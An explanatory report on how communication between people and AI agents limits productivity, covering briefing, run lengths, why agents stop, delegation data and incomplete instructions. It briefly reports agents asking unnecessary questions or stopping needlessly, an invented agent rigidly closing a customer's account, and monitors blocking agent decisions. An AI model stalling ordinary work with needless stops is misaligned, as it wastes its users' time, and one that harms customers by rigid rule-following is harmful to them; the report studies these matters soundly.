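# Information exchange between people and AI agents as a limit on productivity, and designs that let agents work longer on their own

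## What passes between a person and an AI agent, and how can it limit output?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by using tools in repeated steps, such as opening files, running code or sending messages. Unlike a simple chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, and continues until it judges the job done or needs a person. Programmers adopted agents early. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used agents and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

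Agents can now work for hours at a time, or for days with the right set-up. A person still has to tell the agent what to do, answer its questions and judge what it returns. This takes time, and a faster agent does not make the person read or explain any faster. The exchange can therefore limit how much people and agents produce together. Most of the evidence so far comes from programming.

### One task from start to finish

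Suppose a developer maintains a small shop's website, and customers want to download their past orders as a spreadsheet. The developer types a few sentences asking an AI agent to add a download button to the order page, include certain columns, and leave the payment code alone. These instructions, together with any background the developer supplies, form the brief. The agent searches the code, finds where the site stores orders, writes a new function and runs the tests. Then it stops to ask whether cancelled orders should appear in the file, and the developer answers. Later it asks permission to install a library (code that other programmers have published) for writing spreadsheets. Finally it returns a change to five files. The developer reads the change, tries the button, notices that the prices leave out tax, and fixes that line by hand.

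A run, which some sources call a turn, is the work an agent does between one human input and the next, so this task had three runs. Context means the facts, history, rules and files relevant to the task, such as the layout of the code or a company rule about libraries. Intent is what the person wants achieved, including unstated preferences and limits. The developer wanted prices with tax all along, but may not have realised they needed to say so until they opened the file.

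*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model and a harness. The model takes in text and proposes the next action. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a loop to work in. On each pass through the loop, the harness assembles the text the model needs, carries out the proposed action, and adds the result to the text for the next pass. The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, a limit called its context window. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its guide *Agent Harness Design* that long-running agents can outgrow a single window. So an agent may lack a fact because nobody supplied it or because it has since dropped out of the window.

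### Where the person's time goes

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recorded developers' screens for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). On tasks where they could use AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time reviewing output, writing prompts and waiting. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, but studies of newer agents report the same activities.

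A person has to brief an agent before it starts work, and writing the brief takes time. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, on an unfamiliar program of about 67,000 lines. They sorted the developers into four groups by performance and understanding, and the groups spent between 10.6% and 17.5% of session time writing prompts. (These figures include prompts written later in the session, and two of the groups had only one person.) In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 38% said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than the task. One respondent complained of "spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

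Questions and approvals come during the work. An intervention is any human input after the brief, whether the agent asked for it or the person stepped in. The most common reason for stepping in, which 65% of the same respondents gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Agents also stopped to ask a question in 6.8% of the runs in which they wrote code in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions. Approvals may take only seconds, but about 64% of the developers in the survey often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely.

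After the last run, the person reviews and corrects the output. Verification means checking both whether the output is correct and whether it is what the person wanted. Output can pass the first check and fail the second, as the working download button did. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers on their own projects. During review, one developer looked for "the gap between my intent and the result", because a plan never captures everything and the agent guesses the rest. When developers found a fault, they either prompted the agent again or fixed it themselves.

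This last exchange seems to demand the most from people. Respondents to the survey by Wu and colleagues found understanding and reviewing code they had not written the most demanding part of supervision, and 59% rated it very or extremely demanding. Yet 83% also said that agents reduced their workload, so agents can save work even when review is demanding. But in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a survey at one company, verification sometimes took more time than the agent had saved. Of the 67 people who described how they had lost time with agents, 21% named prompting, supplying context and steering, and 18% named verification.

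A developer who turns to other work while an agent runs has to recall, when it stops, what the task was and how far it had got, and later has to find the way back into the other work. This effort is easy to miss because it falls between the exchanges. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents came second on the survey's list of demanding work, at 58%. Haldar, in *Human-Agent Interaction Is Becoming the Bottleneck*, describes the same problem over a whole day, in which a great deal of work was finished but it was hard to reconstruct what it amounted to. Neither source estimates how much time is lost.

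### A time account

The time a developer spends on these exchanges limits how much an agent can raise output. In an invented example, the download button takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 6 minutes on the brief, 4 on answers and approvals, and 15 on review and correction, and the agent works alone for another 35. The developer spends 25 minutes instead of 60, so output per human hour rises to 60/25 = 2.4 times what it was, provided the developer does something equally useful during the agent's 35 minutes.

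Even if the agent finished its part in a second, the developer would still spend 25 minutes, and the gain would still be 2.4 times.

| Case | Human minutes | Elapsed minutes | Output per human hour (by hand = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| With the agent | 25 | 60 | 2.4 |
| Agent works ten times faster | 25 | 28.5 | 2.4 |
| Developer watches every run | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Developer loses 5 minutes at each of three returns | 40 | 75 | 1.5 |
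| Review and correction take 5 minutes, not 15 | 15 | 50 | 4.0 |

The five minutes per return are a guess, but if that guess is right, the time spent coming back would cancel nearly two thirds of the gain.

The ceiling is an instance of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with many processors. In plain words, speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took, so whatever stays slow sets the limit. If a share $p$ of the job becomes $N$ times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes faster by

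$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

and however large $N$ grows, $S$ never passes $1/(1-p)$. Here the agent's share is 35 minutes of 60 and the person's is 25 of 60, which gives a limit of 60/25, or 2.4. (Strictly, the law concerns elapsed time. It yields the same number here because the task with the agent also happens to take 60 minutes from start to finish.) Electric's *Amdahl's law for AI agents* (2026), a company blog post, applies the same reasoning to whole workflows: if 40% of the time needs human judgement, no improvement in the agents can make the work more than 2.5 times faster.

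Adding agents runs into the same limit. Osmani argues in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that only the developer can supply the judgement, so running eight agents merely lengthens the queue of work waiting for it. This is true once the developer has no free time left, but in the account above a second agent could still use the developer's 35 free minutes.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the 25 minutes stay fixed. They do if the agent only gets faster, but a better agent may also need a shorter brief, ask fewer questions and return work with fewer faults. There is some evidence of this in METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which gave people eight hours of their own active time to make a training script run faster with one of two Claude models. With the newer model, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what they reached in eight with the older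 one. But a script's running time is easy to measure, so the result may not carry over to work that is harder to judge. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) found no significant rise in the share of code changes that projects accepted when developers had a better model, though that share was already above 90% and had little room to rise.

Amdahl's law also holds the amount of work fixed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which holds the hours fixed and considers how much more work fits into them. Suppose a researcher's coding becomes four times faster while meetings take as long as ever. If the old day was four hours of each, the same work now takes five hours, a gain of 1.6 times. If the researcher still spends four hours on coding, now with agents, and four in meetings, the day holds what used to be 20 hours of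 work, a gain of 2.5 times. The second figure is the one used in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which also warns that people use agents for extra tasks of lower value. If the extra work is worth less, the gain in value is smaller than 2.5 times.

### Elapsed time, human attention and agent running time

The account separates three quantities that discussions of agents often confuse. Elapsed time is the time from the start of the brief to the accepted result, 60 minutes here. Human attention is the time a person spends on the task, 25 minutes. Agent running time is how long the agent works, 35 minutes. A company with an urgent fault to repair cares about elapsed time, while one with a long list of jobs and few staff should care about human attention.

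Even careful experiments have trouble separating the time a person spends attending to an agent from the time the agent runs. In a study of open-source developers that began in August 2025, some participants found it hard to report how long a task had taken because they often did unrelated work while the agent ran. METR (2026) concluded that its time measurements were unreliable for people who used several agents at once. Its transcript analysis, which covered seven staff members, divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message, once regardless of how many agents were running. This method excludes the agents' running time, but it also excludes windows in which the person reads without typing, as people often do when reviewing work, so it probably misses some of their attention.

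People are not always free to do other work while an agent runs, either. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of people who built software by chatting with an AI tool, waiting for the tool took up a quarter of all recorded time, and the builders mostly just watched. They waited a median of eight seconds at a time before their attention shifted, which is too short for other work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers rarely watched and relied on checking the result, perhaps because they handed over small, simple tasks. Among the developers whom Park and colleagues observed, one used the wait to plan the next piece of work and another watched YouTube. The figure of 2.4 in the account holds only if people use the wait for work, and if the 35 minutes come in stretches long enough to use.

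### Three ways to raise the limit

People can interact with an agent less often by giving it larger tasks and letting it work alone for longer. This reduces interruptions and gives them longer stretches of free time, but it is less clear whether it also reduces human time per unit of work. Liang models human effort as the sum of specifying, verifying, correcting and splitting up the task, and assumes that each grows in proportion to the task's size. Under these assumptions, doubling the task doubles the effort, and better agents reduce the effort per unit of work, but total effort still grows in proportion to task size. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and names cases where they fail: one high-level instruction may settle many later decisions, automatic tests may replace human checking, or an agent may learn as it works. Longer runs are most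 likely to save human attention in those cases.

People and agents can also limit their exchanges to the moments that matter. Danjou, in *The human is the new bottleneck*, wants proven kinds of work to run unattended, risky decisions to go to a person, and one precise question before the work starts instead of five vague ones afterwards. In the account, removing all 4 minutes of answers would raise the gain only from 2.4 to about 2.9 times, though it would also save two returns. The right moments are hard to pick. The agent asked about cancelled orders but never about tax, and a wrong guess can add more time to review than the question would have taken.

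Alternatively, each exchange can carry more, through a brief that conveys more of the intent and returned work that a person can judge quickly. Review is the largest human item in the account, so it offers the largest possible saving. Some of the developers in the study by Park and colleagues also wrote recurring guidance into files that the agent reads at the start of later tasks, so they didn't have to repeat it. But richer exchanges also take time. With *Waypoint* (2026), a tool for reviewing a coding agent's plan, people spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising the plan, against 8.2 minutes with the agent's ordinary planning mode. They made more interventions (83 against 54), and more of these concerned what the software had to do and how to verify it. For the download button, ten extra minutes before the run would save time overall only if they cut more than ten from the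 19 minutes that follow the brief.

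## How long do agents work before returning to people, and what brings them back?

The median run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company timed each run from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question, or was interrupted by the user. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. Runs this short bring the agent back to its users many times a week, because they spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions.

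Only the rarest runs became much longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A developer who starts 50 runs each working day would see one that long about once every four weeks. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons: the number of users had doubled by mid-February, which brought in different kinds of work, and people returning from holiday moved from hobby projects to narrower tasks. The AI newsletter Latent Space interpreted the same data as showing a rebound when Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6.

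Running time only roughly indicates how independently an agent works. The same job takes less time if the model is faster or if the agent splits the work among subagents (helper agents it starts itself). More ambitious requests make runs longer. Anthropic could measure only the net result of these effects, and it could time runs only in Claude Code, where it can follow whole sessions. For agents that customers build on its models, it sees individual actions but cannot link them into runs. The run lengths therefore describe one company's product, used overwhelmingly for programming, in late 2025 and early 2026.

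*SWE-chat*, a later dataset that held almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026, gives a similar picture, with a 99.9th-percentile run of almost an hour. Its value as independent confirmation is limited because about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and the developers all chose to publish their sessions. The types of request may explain why most runs are short. The most common specific request, at 18.2% of prompts, was to explain existing code or behaviour, and an agent can often answer a question about a file in seconds, however capable it is. Another 12.6% of prompts concerned routine operations in Git, the system that records changes to code, and only 12.1% asked for new code.

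There is less evidence about agents outside programming, and it measures their work in steps instead of minutes. Towards AI reports on a survey in which 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took four or fewer.

### What ends a run

To find out why runs stop, Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 completed runs and 500,000 interruptions and group the reasons.

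| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
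| To ask for missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The table leaves out rarer reasons, which account for 8% of Claude's stops and 32% of the interruptions. Claude's column doesn't list finishing the job as a reason, so its percentages seem to cover only stops in which Claude needed something from the user.

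Nearly half of Claude's stops (48%) were to find out what the user wanted, either by offering a choice or by clarifying a request. People also interrupted most often because the agent lacked information. But 14% of interruptions came from users who already had what they needed or who wanted to do the next part themselves, so an interruption does not always mean that the agent has gone wrong.

Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Some questions may come from Plan Mode, a feature in which Claude proposes a plan before it acts.

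In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted 4.5% of runs and pushed back after another 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. About nine in ten objections therefore came after the agent had stopped. A language model also classified the pushback, after the researchers had compared several models with human judgements. Developers who wait until the end to object don't have to watch the agent work, but it may spend the whole run on the wrong thing.

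### Why experienced users both approve and interrupt more

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they give it more freedom and also stop it more often. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission each time, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of runs, while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

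Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because refusing an approval request and interrupting are both ways to stop the agent. The developer in the earlier example told the agent to leave the payment code alone. If the agent must ask before each edit, the developer can refuse a change to a payment file, which isn't an interruption because the agent had already paused. With auto-approval the agent doesn't pause, so a developer who sees it open the payment file has to interrupt. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

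Other explanations are possible, some of which Anthropic raises. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people discovering the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

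The interruption rate also doesn't measure how closely users watched the other 91% of runs. A user may have watched closely and found nothing wrong, or may have been elsewhere. Watching was rare among the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, so we shouldn't assume that people who turn off approvals watch steadily instead.

People are involved in a smaller share of agents' actions when the work is more complex. Anthropic examined about a million individual actions by agents its customers built, and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Both figures are upper limits because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

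### How large the tasks are, and how often agents finish them alone

People now give agents much larger jobs than you would expect from a 45-second run. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) examined requests to Codex, the company's agent for coding and other computer work. By May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes, 70.2% had made one that would take more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours.

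These are shares of users, not of requests, so someone who asked for one day-long job and 500 small ones counts in all three groups. A language model estimated the human time from the transcripts, and OpenAI calls the results directional rather than exact. The sample was 0.1% of individual users, drawn from those who let OpenAI train on their queries, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*. The study estimated how long the tasks would take a person, which is more than the time saved, because that person still has to write the brief and review the result. Axios nevertheless describes the 70.2% as users whose requests would "save" more than an hour of human work. The figures also cover the work users requested, whether or not the agent completed it.

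OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured task success among the company's own researchers, a broad group that includes people who build infrastructure and manage projects. A classifier built on an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may have favoured work that is easy to check.

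The company published a second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), with an updated method. Agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention in March and 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

The two reports are easy to misread together because one gives a percentage of successful tasks and the other a percentage of all tasks. Suppose researchers hand over 100 four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents finish 35 alone and 40 with help, and fail at 25. Then 35% of all tasks succeeded without intervention, while more than half of the successes (40 of 75) needed intervention. The 40 is invented, but the example shows that both findings can be true.

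Results varied widely by type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the second result as a 75% failure rate, but some of those tasks may have succeeded with help, so the actual failure rate could be lower.

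This spread also makes the rise since March hard to interpret. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. For example, if monitoring grew from 10% of the work in March to 40% in October, the overall rate would rise from about 30% to about 47%, even if agents still finished 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving-code jobs. A shift that large may be unlikely, and people could equally have started handing over harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) suggests that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both have played a part. That seems reasonable, but the figures do not show how much each contributed.

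Anthropic has published a different measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which rates how far AI carries out each kind of research and development work at the company and weights the work by the time it would take a human. Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so the figure does not measure how much work Claude does without intervention. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, that Claude rated them, and that none of the work reached the top level, at which AI works with no human involvement.

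The same article reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August, and that another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of those transcripts went to a person each week.

### Why running time, task length and success rate do not match

A single task can produce very different numbers under OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods. Suppose an agent takes 50 minutes to do a job that would take a person six hours, but stops twice for answers, which splits the work into three runs. OpenAI would count a six-hour task that succeeded with interventions. Anthropic's run-length data would contain three entries, the longest 25 minutes. If the agent had needed no answers, Anthropic would have recorded one 50-minute run, and OpenAI would have counted an unaided success on a task still rated at six hours.

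News reports sometimes confuse how long an agent runs with how long a person would need for the same task. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks "took agents" that long, but the hours are an estimate of the time a person would need. The figures do not show that OpenAI's agents routinely run for most of a working day.

Totals of agent time are also hard to interpret because they combine agents working in parallel. OpenAI reported that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily Codex users at the company generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Sixty hours could come from ten agents running for six hours each, or from thousands of runs lasting a minute or two. By October, the average researcher there had 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per day, but The Rundown AI points out that running time measures activity and is a weak indicator of quality.

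Success rates depend on the kind of task and on what counts as help. METR's time horizons give the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually without help. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, choose their own tasks and can step in whenever they like. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even METR's measure is becoming less certain.

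### Can models handle more autonomy than people give them?

Anthropic concludes from its data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, people could get longer runs from today's agents simply by letting them continue. The claim is plausible for some kinds of work, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

Anthropic relies partly on the fact that its longest runs lengthened smoothly. If better models alone had caused this, run length should have jumped at each release. This is a fair reason to think that something else mattered too, such as growing trust among heavy users. It does not show that the models had unused ability, because people may take weeks to switch to a new model and learn what it can do. The longest runs also became shorter after mid-January. Claude presumably did not become less able that month,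 so a change in users or projects can alter run length by itself, and such a change may have contributed to the earlier rise.

Anthropic's internal figures are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If staff had already been giving Claude too much freedom, stepping in less should have led to worse results. But Anthropic released new models during this period, so staff may only have been keeping pace with what Claude could do. People needed to intervene less than before, but it is unclear from these figures whether the remaining 3.3 interventions were necessary.

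Anthropic also contrasts its longest runs, by then about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five human hours half the time. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, but still takes them as a sign that people give agents less autonomy than they can handle. The gap could simply reflect Claude's speed. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, which is a guess, a 42-minute run covers 4.9 hours of human work, about the same as METR's estimate. A 50% success rate is also a poor standard for how much freedom an agent can handle, since few people would leave one alone for an afternoon on those odds unless failures were easy to spot and did little harm.

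OpenAI's reports give some reason for doubt. Its researchers have ample access to agents and practice using them, yet they still intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Even in October, agents finished only about a third of tasks of that size without help. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, since people also step in out of caution or because they have changed their minds. But researchers this experienced would probably have noticed if agents could already do most of this work alone. *SWE-chat* provides similar evidence from more ordinary work, in which developers saved only 59.4% of agent-written code to their projects.

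An experiment could settle much of this by giving people similar tasks, randomly requiring some people to let the agent run longer, and comparing the human time spent and the work accepted. These studies instead record how people chose to use agents, and people probably allow longer runs on tasks where they expect the agent to succeed.

For now, Anthropic's claim seems most likely to hold for routine approvals. Many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed already approved some kinds of action without looking closely, so removing some of those requests would probably do little harm. But approvals made up only 11% of the stops in Anthropic's table. An agent with full permission to act may still need a password or the user's choice between two designs.

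## Why is it hard to tell an agent everything it needs to know?

Sometimes an agent stops to ask which of two designs the user wants because the brief does not contain the answer. The user may have left it out because typing or speaking is too slow to convey everything relevant, or because they did not know the agent would need it. A faster way to communicate would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

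### How much a brief can hold

The 168,000 volunteers in Dhakal and colleagues' *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018) typed 52 words a minute on average. Brysbaert's review *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019) estimates 238 words a minute for adults reading English non-fiction silently and 183 for reading aloud. Giving a spoken brief is slower than reading aloud because the speaker has to think of what to say next, so 150 words a minute is a reasonable guess.

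At that rate, a ten-minute brief holds 1,500 words. The program that Qiao and colleagues gave their developers had about 67,000 lines. If each line has six words, which is another guess, the program has about 400,000 words and would take almost 45 hours to read aloud. The brief would hold less than 0.4% of it.

This comparison overstates the problem, because the agent can read the code itself. The brief only has to include what the agent cannot find, which is often very little. In the earlier example of the download button, the developer could have said "include tax in the prices" in two seconds. They left it out because they didn't think of it, so typing faster would not have helped.

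Speed is a more serious limit when information passes from agents to people. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produced. At Brysbaert's reading speed, a person can read about 286,000 words in half of a 40-hour week.

### Knowledge that is hard to put into words or to move

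Some knowledge can't be put into a brief, however long. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Such knowledge is called tacit. An experienced shop owner may sense that an order is fraudulent but be unable to write a rule that would catch the next one.

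The economist Eric von Hippel used a broader idea, sticky information, in a 1994 paper. Information is sticky when it is hard to move from where it arises to where someone needs it, in a form that person can use. Tacit knowledge is sticky, but so is knowledge that people could put into words when there is too much of it to explain or the listener lacks the background to understand it. What someone has learned from ten years of dealing with one customer may be sticky in this way.

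Von Hippel argued that when a problem requires sticky information from two places, the work tends to move back and forth between them. Work with agents seems to fit this pattern. After an hour in the files, the agent has the details of the code in its context window, while the owner knows the shop and its customers, and both bodies of knowledge are hard to transfer in full. If the back-and-forth takes too much effort, von Hippel expected people to divide the problem so that each part needs information from only one place, or to work on making the information easier to move. The developers who wrote recurring guidance into files for their agents were doing the latter.

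Experienced people sometimes give incomplete instructions because they assume a junior colleague knows what they know. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw on research about this problem in aviation and medicine, and expect similar mistakes when people or agents delegate to AI. This is plausible, although their paper proposes a framework and does not test it.

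### Why written rules leave gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what should happen in every situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every case and writing down the unlikely ones is not worth the effort. Briefs for AI agents are incomplete for the same two reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made this comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), and pointed out that people fill the gaps in their contracts with shared norms and, if necessary, the courts. An AI system may fill the gaps in a brief differently.

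Suppose the shop also sells to schools and companies on credit. The owner gives an agent the written policy, which is to send a reminder when an invoice is 30 days overdue and close the account at 60. One local school pays only once a term, which the owner agreed to by phone years ago. When the school's invoice is 60 days overdue, the agent closes its account, a week before the school places its largest order of the year.

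The agent followed the policy exactly. The owner could have explained the exception in one sentence, but had always handled the invoices alone and no longer thought of the school as an exception. A general instruction to watch for unusual cases would help only if the agent could recognise one. The school's payment history might suggest that it was an exception, but a bad customer could also always pay late.

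A human bookkeeper might have hesitated before closing a school's account, but Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI agents hesitate too little. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions people carry out without thinking critically about them. They argue that current AI systems comply with nearly anything that does not trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through a chain of agents without any of them questioning it.

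### What happens when the brief leaves something out

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much worse agents perform when information is missing from their instructions. They started with tasks that agents could do at least partly and used a language model to remove one or two pieces of information from the instructions. They then tested five models on the altered tasks, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In some trials, the agent could question a simulated user who knew the missing facts.

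On a set of 100 tasks that require outside tools, Opus 4.5 had solved every original task in at least one of three attempts. With information missing it solved 47, and when it could ask questions it solved 78. The results depended on the kind of information removed:

| What was missing | Example of the gap | Solved without asking | Solved when able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary", but for whom and how long? | 42.3% | 73.1% |
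| Constraint | "List top customers", but top by what measure? | 36.7% | 77.5% |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset", but which one? | 40.8% | 83.7% |
| Background, such as jargon or who is meant | "Send the report to the team", but which team? | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The agent managed well without the background information, but this row deserves little weight because its percentages suggest it covers only about 12 cases. The study's design also explains part of the overall drop. Pu and colleagues chose original tasks that the models could solve, and in half of the altered versions they kept, agents had failed every time without the missing information. The study therefore shows that small omissions can ruin a task, but not how often omissions in ordinary briefs do so.

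The drop was smaller for software repair, where GPT-5.2 fell from 88% to 69% but reached 91% when it could ask questions. The agent may have found some of the missing facts in the code. But this set contained fewer altered tasks that agents always failed (31 of 100), which could explain much of the difference.

Vague wording can be worse than saying nothing. When instructions mentioned "the file" without naming it, agents often made a confident wrong guess. They were more likely to notice the gap when the instructions omitted the information entirely.

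### Why adding the details later does not fully repair a brief

People often start with a rough request and supply details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested how well models cope with this by splitting complete instructions, such as a school maths problem about making snowballs, into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. The tests covered more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents.

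When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, they scored on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a list in a single message. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse (a 16% drop), but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. Models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on those assumptions after the user had supplied the real details.

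GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 93.0 on four of the tasks when it received the full instruction at once and 59.1 when the instruction was split across the conversation. The score rose to 76.6 when the user restated everything in a final message, and it was 90.9 when the same list was given in a fresh conversation. The last message held all the information in both of these cases, so the earlier conversation probably caused the difference of about 14 points.

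The test is artificial in ways that could bias the result in either direction. A real user would often give more than one fact at a time, and nobody told the models that more information was coming. But the simulated user always supplied every necessary fact in the end, and real users may not.

All of those models are now old. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with five models, two of them much newer. All five still did worse when the instruction came in pieces. On a 100-point scale, scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B, a small model.

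Luna's 13.7-point loss is not directly comparable with the 2025 results, because the second test seems to have been milder. GPT-4o took part in both experiments, and its average loss over the six tasks was about 28 points in the first and 19.3 in the second. Within the newer experiment, Luna lost 29% less than GPT-4o, which is real progress, but most of the loss remained. Grok had the highest score on complete instructions and still lost more than Luna, so doing well on a well-specified task does not guarantee that a model can piece one together.

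Li and colleagues also replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the models write the final answer again. This raised the average score by only 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that called software tools but fell by 13 points on coding tasks, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful code as well as bad guesses. Removing earlier replies therefore doesn't reliably help, at least when nothing replaces the useful parts.

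Access to documents doesn't remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models that could retrieve documents to answer questions requiring several facts. On average, every retrieval method did worse when the question arrived in pieces. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 points on the first question to 59.0 on the follow-ups. This result is weaker evidence because follow-up questions may be harder.

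These experiments used short conversations. An agent that works for an hour has more chances to find a missing fact, but also more time to build on a wrong assumption. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to long agent tasks.

### Does missing context limit what firms delegate?

The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and companies use Claude, examined transcripts from companies that connect Claude directly to their own software. In 77% of the transcripts, the company mostly handed over the task instead of working through it with Claude, so it often had little opportunity to provide missing information later.

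For each type of task, Anthropic compared the average length of companies' input with the average length of Claude's output. Input that was 1% longer was associated with output that was 0.38% longer. By this estimate, a task with ten times as much input has only about 2.4 times as much output. Anthropic assumes that companies send only what the task needs, because they pay by the amount of text they send. It also treats longer output as a rough sign of a more complex task. If both assumptions hold, complex work needs a lot of context, and firms that cannot gather it may be unable to delegate such work, however good the model is.

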